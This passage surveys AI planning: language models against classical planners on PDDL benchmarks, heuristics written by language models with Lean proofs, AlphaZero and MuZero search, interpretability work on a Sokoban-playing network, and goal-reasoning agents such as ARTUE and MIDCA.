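Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 problems. Scorpion Maidu, a joint winner of the 2023 plan-quality track, solved 234. DecStar solved 227 and LAMA solved 204. The last column of the table shows Gemini's results when random strings replaced all the names.

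| Domain | Task | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 28 | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | Make sandwiches for children, some with allergies | 18 | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles | 10 | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | Carry passengers in a lift | 45 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and pictures with several rovers | 34 | 31 | 16 | 15 |
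| Sokoban | Push boxes to marked squares | 21 | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 15 | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | | 204 | 234 | 245 | 231 |

With the ordinary names, the planners still lead in four domains, and in Rovers LAMA solved more than twice as many problems as Gemini. The ranking therefore depends on which domains are included. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would lead Gemini by 211 to 201. Using the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 problems. Gemini's lead is small, but language models have improved greatly. GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205.

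Models still solve fewer problems after renaming. GPT-5 dropped from 205 solved to 152, and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer, a drop of about 6 percent, which is hard to explain if it was matching familiar words.

Random names do not completely hide a domain. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four domains. It often recognised Sokoban, for example, from the pattern of squares and pushes. This recognition does not appear to explain its success, because renaming should then have hurt it more in the domains it failed to identify. The number of problems it solved fell by 7 in each group, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in those it did not.

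Several of the valid plans have more than 200 steps, and one that GPT-5 wrote for the lift domain has 1,729. The validator would have rejected that plan if any action had been impossible when its turn came.

The language models need far more computing than the planners, which run on one processor core and typically finish within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. Gemini wrote much more reasoning when the names were random, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A model's plan is not guaranteed to work, so users still need a validator to check it.

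### Where the ability came from

Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 probably improved because it was trained on problems that require reasoning. OpenAI has published little about this training, but DeepSeek described its own method in January 2025. The model writes several attempts at a mathematics or programming problem, each with its reasoning before the answer. A program checks the answers, and reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write the kind of text that led to correct ones. Nobody shows the model how to reason, but during DeepSeek's training its attempts became longer and it began to go back over its own steps.

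Writing the reasoning down helps because a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token. It can hardly keep track of 50 blocks through 30 moves if it has to answer at once, but writing down the blocks' positions after each move gives it a record to continue from.

Planning problems suit this kind of training because a validator can supply the reward. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* uses planning problems to produce rewards for individual steps of reasoning. OpenAI and Google have not published the problems they trained on, so these may have included planning problems.

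A model can also plan a little without writing out the plan. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They found that a representation of the word "rabbit" was active inside the model before it wrote the first word of the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When they suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The model had formed a very small plan by picking an ending and then choosing words that would reach it. This result is not evidence about plans with hundreds of steps.

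### What the written reasoning shows

The best evidence of how models make long plans is the reasoning they write before they answer. In this reasoning, Corrêa and colleagues found a mixture of general problem-solving and methods specific to one domain. In Blocksworld, Gemini often puts every block on the table and then builds the required stacks. This well-known method always works and needs almost no search, but it wastes moves.

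In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, on their own Blocksworld problems. In one of them, 50 blocks stand in six towers, and block b3 has to go on top of b16. The model sees only a shuffled list of facts, such as "b34 is on b3". According to a summary of its reasoning, it used these facts to work out which blocks were in the way, and found seven above b3 and three above b16. Moving each of the ten to the table takes two actions, and moving b3 takes another two, so the shortest plan has 22 actions.

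When Gemini succeeded, it used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, however long the plan was. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model works through a search step by step in its own text. They saw only summaries of its reasoning, but the steady ratio supports their conclusion. Gemini could also solve large problems when the researchers restated Blocksworld as abstract operations on a graph, with no mention of blocks or towers.

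Their comparison with classical planners is less convincing. They report that Gemini matched the shortest possible plans almost perfectly on problems where LAMA failed, but LAMA had only 60 seconds per problem. The problems were also unusually easy to divide up, because each tower held at most one block that mattered. In a harder series, with two such blocks per tower, Gemini still solved about 58 percent of the problems but found the shortest plan for only 10 percent. Even in the easier series, with one such block per tower, it found the shortest plan for only 21 percent.

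### Acting, giving up and describing the domain

A model that can write a complete plan does not necessarily follow one when it acts. For *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote 50 problems in plain English, ten of them impossible. The best configuration solved 78 percent of the solvable problems when models had to submit a whole plan, but none solved more than 40 percent when they acted one step at a time and any action with an unmet precondition ended the attempt.

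This result is strange, because acting was no harder than planning in this test. A model could have worked out the whole plan from the description and then carried it out. Instead, the models mostly acted without looking at the current state, and most failed attempts ended with an illegal action.

The models were even worse at recognising impossible problems, identifying fewer than 10 percent of them. Rao and Georgeff's 1995 agent loop had an explicit step for dropping impossible goals, but the agent first had to realise that a goal was impossible, which is the difficult part. One of the four models tested was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small and fairly old model, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026.

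Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They tested downloadable models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 planning questions. Larger models, and models that reasoned for longer, were better at judging whether an action is possible and what it changes, but hardly any better at finding landmarks or judging whether a state can be reached. A model with this weakness would tend to miss impossible problems, because their goals can't be reached. The pattern may not hold for much larger models.

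Test conditions can make models look worse at planning than they are. For example, *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) limits each answer to 2,048 tokens, which would be enough for about 43 steps at Gemini's rate of 47 tokens a step.

All these tests start from a correct description of the domain, which somebody has to write. In *ALPSBench*, presented in June 2026, Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues asked nine models to write the actions for 24 new domains from short descriptions. Most of the results were valid PDDL. To see whether they were also right, the researchers checked whether plans made with the model's version worked in the human version, and the other way round. At best, a model matched the human version in 5 of the 16 easier domains.

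In the eight hardest domains, the most common fault was that the model's version was too permissive, usually because a precondition was missing. In *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu suggest that this happens because people tend to state what an action does but not the conditions it requires. Someone explaining how to deliver a parcel will rarely mention that the door must be unlocked. Models tested on checking a domain model in *ALPSBench* also had the most trouble spotting missing conditions and effects.

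Language models repair domain models more accurately than an older symbolic method, but less dependably. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) tested both approaches on 12 competition domains with deliberately inserted errors. Each method received a score from 0 to 1 that combined the share of its repairs that were right with the share of the errors it found. The best model, GLM 5.2, scored 0.87 and the symbolic method 0.49. The symbolic method looks for the smallest change that makes a set of test plans work as they should, and it ignores what the names mean. A language model can use the names to guess, for example, that "unload" should require a package on board. However, the symbolic method's repairs pass every test plan by design, while GLM 5.2's passed only 82 percent on average.

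### Models that write heuristics

Jendrik Seipp, who helped show that language models can rival planners, doesn't recommend using them to plan directly. In a talk at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026), he argued that having a model build parts of a planner is usually faster and cheaper, and that it uses far less energy. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) see the whole field moving in this direction.

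In 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp had models write several heuristics for each domain as Python programs, and kept the ones that did best on training problems. They then used these heuristics in an ordinary search on new problems. With the strongest of them, the search solved more problems than it did with good general-purpose heuristics, but its plans were not guaranteed to be the shortest possible.

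A*, a search method from 1968, gives that guarantee if its heuristic is *admissible*, meaning that it never overestimates the distance to the goal. Testing can't establish this, because the heuristic may overestimate in an untested state. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) therefore had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write each heuristic together with a mathematical proof that it is admissible. The proof checker Lean verified the proofs.

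The heuristic for the lift domain adds 2 for each passenger still waiting, who has to get in and out, and 1 for each passenger already in the lift, who only has to get out. It then adds 1 for each floor other than the current one where the lift must still stop. Suppose the lift is on floor 1, Ann is waiting on floor 2 to go to floor 5, and Bob is in the lift and also going to floor 5. The estimate is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, and the shortest plan also has five actions: go to floor 2, let Ann in, go to floor 5, let Ann out, let Bob out.

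One can prove that such an estimate is never too high by showing that it is 0 at the goal and that no action lowers it by more than 1. If the estimate is 5, reaching the goal must then take at least five actions.

Writing and proving a heuristic took an average of 70 minutes and cost about $17 per domain. On 900 problems from ten competition domains, LeanPlan found the shortest plan for 281, and Scorpion, a leading planner for such problems, found it for 221. On three domains invented for the experiment, which the model could not have seen in public training data, LeanPlan found the shortest plan for 67 problems and Scorpion for 51. Each planner had only five minutes per problem.

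Most of LeanPlan's advantage on the competition domains comes from Spanner, where it solved 72 problems and Scorpion solved 30. There, each spanner can tighten only one nut and the worker can't walk back, so a worker who passes too many spanners without picking them up cannot finish. The model's heuristic detects this at once. Scorpion still did slightly better in four of the ten domains.

People wrote TLPlan's domain-specific advice by hand, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol worked from a PDDL file and some practice problems. People still had to write that file, but they no longer had to supply advice on how to solve the problems.

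### A new concept or an old search?

Much of what the models write down follows planning methods already known in 1971. When Gemini needs block b3 and finds b34 on top of it, it works on moving b34 first. This makes a subgoal of an unmet precondition, as STRIPS did. On this evidence, a sceptic could call a language model a very expensive way to run an old search method. Language models are also less reliable than planners.

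People programmed STRIPS to work backwards from the goal and FF to ignore delete lists, whereas Gemini learned its methods in training and uses different ones for different domains. Corrêa and colleagues note that models do particularly well where the same pattern of actions repeats, as in Childsnack and Spanner. Gemini solved 84 of the 90 problems in those two domains even when the names were random and it did not recognise the domains. LAMA, which searches each problem from scratch, solved 33.

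Language models learn how to plan from text and from rewards for correct answers. This is a new source of planning knowledge, and therefore a conceptual advance in plan formation. Better perception can't explain this result, since the models and the planners read the same files. Faster hardware was necessary, because nobody in 1999 could have trained such a model, but a faster computer would not have enabled FF to write a heuristic for Spanner and prove that it was admissible. The case for a new search algorithm is much weaker, because the published reasoning consists of steps that a designer in 1999 could have followed and programmed. Goal selection plays no part in these tests.

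Kambhampati's explanation may still be partly right. Putting all the blocks on the table is a known strategy, and Gemini may well have retrieved it from its training data. But Gemini still has to apply the strategy correctly to a new problem, sometimes for hundreds of steps and with meaningless names. PlanBench showed that the models of 2022 and 2023 could not do that.

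## Game-playing programs that learn what to search

Several years before language models could plan, other programs had learned to do so by playing games. Every program receives the exact position in a board game, so better perception cannot explain improvements in play.

### Deep Blue, TD-Gammon and Dyna

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used *alpha-beta search*, which follows possible moves and replies and drops a line of play once it finds that one of the players has a better alternative. Deep Blue could not follow most lines to the end of the game, so it scored the positions where it stopped, using hand-written rules about features such as pawn structure and king safety. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, reports that 480 custom chips provided most of its computing power. According to Schaeffer (2001), in *A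 Gamut of Games*, Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, while Kasparov examined two.

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes TD-Gammon, a program that learned to score backgammon positions by playing against itself. After each move, it adjusted its score for the previous position towards its score for the new one. At the end of a game, it used the actual result instead of an estimate, and over many games the effect of these results spread back to earlier and earlier positions. TD-Gammon came close to the best human players while looking only two or three moves ahead. Some researchers suspected that backgammon was unusually easy to learn in this way, partly because the dice lead a program into many different positions.

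Richard Sutton's Dyna, described in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990), learns to find its way to a goal by trial and error. It also records the effect of each action, and between real steps it practises on imagined ones drawn from this record. A delivery robot built this way could find one door locked and then lower its estimate of every route through that door without trying them all. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* adds that the learned model may often be wrong, and that the program plans in the background to improve its policy, so it can act on what it perceives without stopping to plan.

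### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from only the rules and games against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a value for the position, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

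The program uses these numbers in *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that dates from 2006. The search builds a tree of possible continuations by repeating three steps:

1. Start from the current position and keep choosing moves until the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Add that position, and use the network to get its value and the probabilities of its moves.
3. Go back along the path, adding one to the count of each move on it and updating the move's average value.

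In each position s, the search chooses the move a with the highest score:

Q(s,a) + c·P(s,a)·√N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value found so far after move a, P(s,a) is the network's probability for the move, N(s,a) is how often the search has tried it, and N(s) is the total number of tries for all moves from s. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second adds a bonus for moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. *OptionZero* (2025) traces this rule to work by Christopher Rosin in 2011.

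Suppose a player can either capture a knight or make a quiet rook move. The search has made 16 tries from this position, and c is 1.25:

| | Capture | Rook move |
|---|---|---|
| Network's probability, P | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Tries so far, N(s,a) | 15 | 1 |
| Average value, Q | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Bonus | 1.25 × 0.8 × 4 / 16 = 0.25 | 1.25 × 0.2 × 4 / 2 = 0.50 |
| Score | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The search tries the rook move, although its average is lower. If the move leads to a position worth −0.30 to the player, its average falls to −0.10 and its score to about 0.24. The capture now scores 0.56, so the search returns to the capture. If the new position is worth 0.70 instead, the rook move's average rises to 0.40 and its score to about 0.74, and the search tries it again.

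AlphaZero runs 800 of these simulations for each move in its training games, and mostly plays the moves it has tried most. After each game, it adjusts the network to reduce the following error for the positions that came up:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the result of the game, v is the value the network predicted, p(a) is the network's probability for move a, and π(a) is the share of tries that the search gave to that move. (The full formula also has a small penalty for large weights in the network.) The first term trains the network to predict who will win, and the second trains it to recommend the moves that the search favoured. If the search finds that the quiet rook move is best, the network becomes more likely to suggest such moves immediately, and later searches start from better suggestions.

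After four hours of training, AlphaZero played better than Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew 72. Its strength can't have come from examining more positions, because it examined 80,000 a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million and Deep Blue had examined 200 million twenty years earlier.

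AlphaZero still depended on modern hardware, because evaluating a position with a large network takes far more arithmetic than applying Deep Blue's rules. It generated its training games on 5,000 specialised processors. AlphaZero and Stockfish also ran on different kinds of machine in their match, so the result does not compare their methods alone. In 2020, Stockfish's developers replaced many of its handwritten scoring rules with a small neural network but kept alpha-beta search, and the program became much stronger. Learned evaluation therefore seems to matter more than the particular kind of search. AlphaZero's clearer achievement is its generality. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong, whereas earlier programs needed knowledge specific to their game.

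### A model without a description of the board

AlphaZero still relied on people to program the rules. Its search used them to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind researchers replaced all three uses with a model that the program learns. The program, MuZero, has three connected parts:

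- The *representation function* turns recent observations, such as board positions or frames of a video game, into an array of numbers called a hidden state.
- The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The *prediction function* takes a hidden state and returns a value and a probability for each action, like AlphaZero's network.

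MuZero's search works much like AlphaZero's, but it uses the dynamics function to step from one hidden state to the next. To train the model, the program starts from a position in a past game and feeds in the next five actions it took. It then adjusts all three parts together so that their predictions match the rewards it received, the values it later estimated or observed, and the actions its search favoured.

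This training doesn't require the hidden state to describe the board. If the pattern on a wall in a video game never affects the score, the model can ignore it. The game supplies the legal moves for the current position, but the model has no list of them for later positions. Deeper in the tree, the search relies on the network having learned to give almost no probability to moves that never occur. The search can continue past checkmate, where the network should keep predicting the same result.

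*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) added a decoder to MuZero that turns its hidden states back into pictures, and the pictures of Go boards were clear. Changing the weight given to these pictures in training had no clear effect on how well MuZero played, so being able to reproduce the board does not seem to make a model much better for planning.

MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength in Go. It scored higher than the best earlier learning program in 42 of 57 Atari video games. In Go, it trained with searches of about a tenth of a second, but could then search for up to ten seconds as effectively as a program with the exact rules.

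This domain model is much narrower than one written for STRIPS. People can give a STRIPS planner any goal that its vocabulary can express, whereas MuZero's model predicts rewards for one game and may lack information needed for a different goal. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that the model can also become less accurate as the play it evaluates differs more from its training data. This limits the search's ability to discover new ways of playing.

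### How much the search contributes

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues measured what search adds to MuZero by removing it from different stages, in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020). They used eight tasks, including two Atari games, Go on a small board, Sokoban and the control of simulated bodies. They scored results on a scale where a random policy gets 0 percent and the full program gets 100 percent.

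| Where MuZero searches more than one step ahead | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7% |
| To work out what the network should learn | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and when choosing actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search comes during training. In a separate comparison, turning off search in fully trained programs lowered performance by only 7.4 percentage points. Search after training helped strongly only in small-board Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum. By then, the network had learned to recommend most of the actions a search would have found. Dyna worked in a similar way.

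The search often didn't need to be deep either. Looking two steps ahead during training gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Searching longer after training could make results worse, probably because errors in the learned model accumulated. Using 625 simulations per action gave slightly worse results than using the usual number. Replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator typically added only about 2 points.

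The network's guidance mattered more. When Hamrick and colleagues switched to a search that ignored the network's recommendations and tried every action in turn, performance collapsed even with the perfect simulator. Search also helped little with unfamiliar problems. In a simplified Pac-Man, searching with a perfect simulator improved scores on new mazes somewhat, but training on such mazes helped far more.

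These tasks may understate the value of search. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular test environments don't require sophisticated reasoning. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that longer searches helped MuZero much more in full-sized Go than in Atari games.

### Plans inside networks that nobody taught to search

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind team trained a network to play the game by reinforcement learning alone. The network had no search procedure and was not trained to predict the effects of its actions. Its memory had a group of cells for each square of the board, and the network updated this memory three times before every move.

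After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99 percent of new levels in the easiest set. Several networks with a built-in structure for planning solved 56 to 84 percent. The first network also solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. Guez and colleagues took this as a sign of planning, but a network might behave this way for other reasons.

Two teams later looked inside such networks. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used *probes*, which are very simple programs that predict a chosen fact from a network's activity. For each square, their probe read the 32 numbers in one layer of the network's memory for that square and predicted whether a box would later leave it and, if so, in which direction. The predicted directions usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. Probes that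 saw only the board did much worse, so the network itself must have worked out the routes. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, could predict over 90 percent of box movements 50 steps in advance.

A probe might read out information that the network never uses, so both teams also changed the plan to see what happened. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They altered the memory so that it represented "never" along the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8 percent of cases. It pushed a box along the long route in 80.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent when they made random changes of the same size.

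Taufeeque and colleagues used harder, standard levels. Their changes redirected a box as intended in 49.3 percent of cases, or 82.5 percent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted any success. The network seemed to resist changes that would obviously have trapped a box. When the researchers stopped interfering, it usually formed a better plan and followed it.

Extra time improves the plan itself. Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, and the routes they read from the network's memory became steadily more accurate. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six such steps raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points, mainly by preventing the player from pushing the first box too early. The network had also learned to gain time by sometimes walking the player in a circle before touching a box, although every step carried a small penalty. The plan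 improved about 60 percent faster during these circles than at comparable moments, and letting the network compute for six steps before its first move eliminated about three quarters of the early circles.

It was still unclear whether the network was searching, which Taufeeque and colleagues defined as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. They found no sign that it compared plans by value, but had little confidence in this negative result. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, presented at a major machine-learning conference in 2026, gives a more detailed answer. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how the connections in the network build a route:

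1. Activity starts next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It spreads forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a few squares at a time.
3. If a route runs into a wall, negative activity travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another route form.
4. If a box has two possible routes, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

This is a form of *bidirectional search*, which programmers have known for decades. The connections must also encode where each push takes a box in order to move activity to the correct next square, so the network had learned part of a domain model without being explicitly trained to. Erasing the memory that carried the routes from one step to the next reduced the success rate by 57.6 percent, while erasing the remaining memory reduced it by 10.5 percent. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four other networks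 that they had trained separately.

The network's design suits this task because its memory has the same layout as the board and each square affects its neighbours. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a different type of network and in another game, but left open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in any environment.

### Which parts were new?

Many of AlphaZero's ideas date from the 1990s or earlier. Deep Blue searched ahead, and TD-Gammon learned to evaluate positions from its own games. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel's draughts program used the results of its search to improve its scoring of positions. AlphaZero added a network that learns from the search which moves are worth considering, and then guides the next search. Deep Blue's designers had to write such guidance by hand, so this is a conceptual advance in plan formation under a broad definition, though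 it combines known ideas more than it introduces new ones.

MuZero learns its own description of the situation, containing only what helps it predict rewards and good actions. Choosing what to describe had been one of the main jobs people did for earlier planners. Someone had to decide that rooms and doors mattered for STRIPS. Sutton's program already learned the model it planned with, but people had decided that its states would be locations in a maze. Nobody had a representation like MuZero's in 1999. DeepMind tried the idea in 2017, before MuZero, in a simpler program that predicted values but chose no actions.

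The Sokoban network is also new in kind in another way, because it learned its search procedure during training. The algorithm would not have surprised a designer in 1999, who would have had to program it. The language models that work through Blocksworld problems learned their methods similarly, although they write out most of the steps.

Goal selection has not changed to a comparable degree. People set the reward, which may be winning, a video game's score or completing a level, and the programs choose only how to earn it. But a network may not learn exactly what its designers rewarded. Although the Sokoban training penalised every step, the network does not represent the length of the routes it plans. It usually prefers a shorter route only because that route connects a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths.

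AlphaZero and MuZero search again from the actual position before every move, so they don't need a separate way to correct a plan when the opponent makes an unexpected reply. This is an old strategy that took too much computation for Shakey. It can't undo a fatal mistake. Once a Sokoban level has become impossible, the network keeps the player walking in circles until time runs out. MuZero also doesn't update its model during a game, so if the rules changed halfway through, it would keep planning with the old ones. Fikes's design, by contrast, let Shakey correct its map during a task.

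## Agents built to choose their own goals

People set the goals or rewards for competition planners, chess programs and MuZero. Researchers have also tried to let systems make some of these choices, starting with cases where a system has more goals than it can achieve.

### More goals than one plan can achieve

The delivery robot has three parcels in the mail room. One is a contract for a room at the western end of the corridor. The others, a letter and some books, are for two rooms in the east, one beyond the other. Someone has given each delivery a value, measured in the same units as the battery power the robot uses on the round trip.

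| Deliveries | Value | Battery cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| Letter | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| Books | 7 | 10 | −3 |
| Letter and books | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| All three | 22 | 20 | 2 |

The robot should leave the contract behind and deliver the other two, even though the contract is worth the most and neither of the others would justify a trip by itself. The robot can't choose its goals before it plans, because the benefit of pursuing one goal depends on the rest of the plan. A scheduler that takes requests in order of priority, like the one on Perseverance, would schedule the contract first, and 15 units of battery wouldn't be enough to deliver anything else as well.

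This is called *oversubscription planning*. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, cites a 2004 paper on it by David Smith, who worked on NASA missions for which scientists request more observations than there is time to make. In 2009, Emil Keyder and Héctor Geffner showed that an ordinary planner can handle such problems. For each parcel, the designer adds an action "give up this delivery" that costs as much as the parcel is worth, and requires the planner either to deliver the parcel or to give it up. Delivering everything then costs 20, delivering nothing costs 22, and giving up only the contract costs 10 + 9 = 19, so the planner chooses the best goals by finding the lowest-cost plan. On problems from the 2008 competition, ordinary planners with this conversion did better than planners designed for oversubscription.

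Choosing among given goals thus turned out to be planning with some extra penalties. Remote Agent's planner could reject low-priority requests in 1999, and AEGIS ranks rocks by criteria that scientists set. Later planners choose better, but people still supply every goal and its value.

### Goals formed in response to surprises

An agent can also form a goal that was not on its list. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, presented ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), which repeats the following cycle:

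1. *Expectation.* Along with each plan, the planner returns the state it expects after every action.
2. *Discrepancy.* After each action, the agent compares the actual state with the expected one.
3. *Explanation.* If they differ, it looks for a cause, which may be something it can't observe.
4. *New goal.* It forms a goal that suits the explanation.
5. *Choice.* It adds this goal to those it already has and decides which to pursue now.

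Suppose an agent in a strategy game is bringing a harvesting vehicle back to base, and the vehicle unexpectedly takes damage. The agent infers that an enemy is hiding nearby, forms the goal of setting up defences, and achieves it before bringing the vehicle home.

In a Navy training simulation, Molineaux and colleagues found that every component of ARTUE contributed to its performance. Tests published in 2013 added three scenarios from the game Battle of Survival, in which the agent had to gather resources, escort a vehicle past hidden enemies, and explore a map where some routes were blocked. An agent with goal reasoning did better than an agent that planned only once and another that kept replanning for its original goal.

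Georgeff and Lansky's PRS already switched to a new task when a warning light came on. ARTUE also explains what caused an event, which lets it respond to an enemy it hasn't seen. Remote Agent inferred hidden causes too, but it used them to repair equipment or replan for goals it already had. ARTUE's combination of switching tasks and inferring hidden causes is a modest conceptual advance.

ARTUE chose new goals using hand-written rules that specified which goals suited which situations. Aha acknowledges that if designers could list the right goal for every situation, goal reasoning would be mere look-up. A 2013 version replaced the rules with three general motives: to satisfy the operators, to conserve resources and options, and to visit new states. It scored each possible goal by how well a plan for it would serve each motive, weighted by how urgent that motive was at the time. In a simulated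 world of Mars rovers, it did about as well as the original, even though it had no rules written for that world. This is progress if measured by how much people must write for each new job.

Goal-driven autonomy depends on the agent noticing when events differ from what it expected. When researchers tried it on an underwater vehicle, the vehicle once strayed far off course because its low-level software estimated its motion incorrectly. The software didn't report the error, so the agent detected no discrepancy to explain.

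### Changing a goal in MIDCA

MIDCA, an agent design by Michael Cox and others, has one cycle that deals with the world and a second that monitors the first. In 2017, Cox's group tested whether it helps to change a goal that has become unachievable. The agent had to build towers of blocks held together with mortar, and scored a point for each block and another for each mortared joint. When the planner found no plan because there was too little mortar, the second cycle detected the failure and relaxed the goal from a mortared tower to an ordinary stack.

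Over 260 runs, the agent did as well with fixed goals as with changeable ones when mortar was plentiful. When mortar was scarce, the agent with fixed goals could end up with no points, while the agent with changeable goals still got points for its blocks. This is unsurprising, since the agent with fixed goals couldn't switch to a lesser goal. An oversubscription planner that knew the points could also have chosen the ordinary stack.

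*The Problem with Problems* (Cox, 2020) gives an example in which MIDCA controls a simulated underwater vehicle ordered to clear mines from two areas of a harbour. On the way to the first area, MIDCA finds an unexpected mine and infers that an enemy vessel laid it. Because the mine lies outside the shipping lane, MIDCA only forms the goal of avoiding it. Later it finds another unexpected mine inside the lane, where ships are in danger. MIDCA forms the goal of clearing this one, adds that goal to its list and changes its plan.

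Nobody had asked MIDCA to clear that mine, but people had supplied the explanation about enemy vessels and the knowledge that a mine in the lane is a threat. Clearing it could also be seen as part of a goal MIDCA already served, keeping ships safe. Any planner creates subgoals when a precondition is unmet, as STRIPS did. Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues acknowledge in *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems* that researchers can't yet say precisely which problems call for a new goal rather than a repaired plan.

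Paredes and Ruml argue in *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning* that a separate goal reasoner may be unnecessary. They built a simplified version of the Battle of Survival scenarios, in which delivering food adds 50 points, each move subtracts 1 and meeting an enemy subtracts 10. Fetching food from seven squares away takes 14 moves there and back, for a net 36 points, while fetching it from four squares away nets 42. Their planner has incomplete information about where things are, so before each move it generates several complete worlds that fit its observations, plans in each and takes the action with the best average result.

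This planner turned back early when it came across nearer food, gave up on food it could not reach, and brought a defender along before any enemy had appeared. Goal reasoning was supposed to explain these behaviours. Paredes and Ruml show that a suitable reward can replace explicit rules for changing goals, at least in small worlds, although someone still has to set the reward values, such as 50 for food. However, they did not run ARTUE in their simplified world, and two of the three experiments used a single map. They also don't claim that one such planner would cope with very large problems.

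### Rewards for learning something

In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a reward that mentions no particular task. One part of his program learns to predict what it will observe next, and another chooses actions. Rewarding prediction errors would send the program towards unfamiliar things, but it might then watch static on a television forever, because random noise never becomes predictable. Schmidhuber therefore also proposed a reward for *learning progress*:

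reward = prediction error before learning − prediction error after learning

Suppose a robot is rewarded for reducing its prediction error, and can either watch a light that flickers at random or experiment with a door handle. After an hour of watching the light, its error is still 0.5, so the reward is 0. Experimenting with the handle reduces its error from 0.5 to 0.3, so the reward is 0.2. Once the robot has learned what the handle does, the error stops falling and the robot moves on to something else.

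In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner tested a reward of this kind on a robot dog placed on a baby's play mat. The robot moved from easier activities to harder ones as its progress slowed. In 2018, an OpenAI program that received extra reward for unfamiliar screens beat the average human score in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that MuZero scored none.

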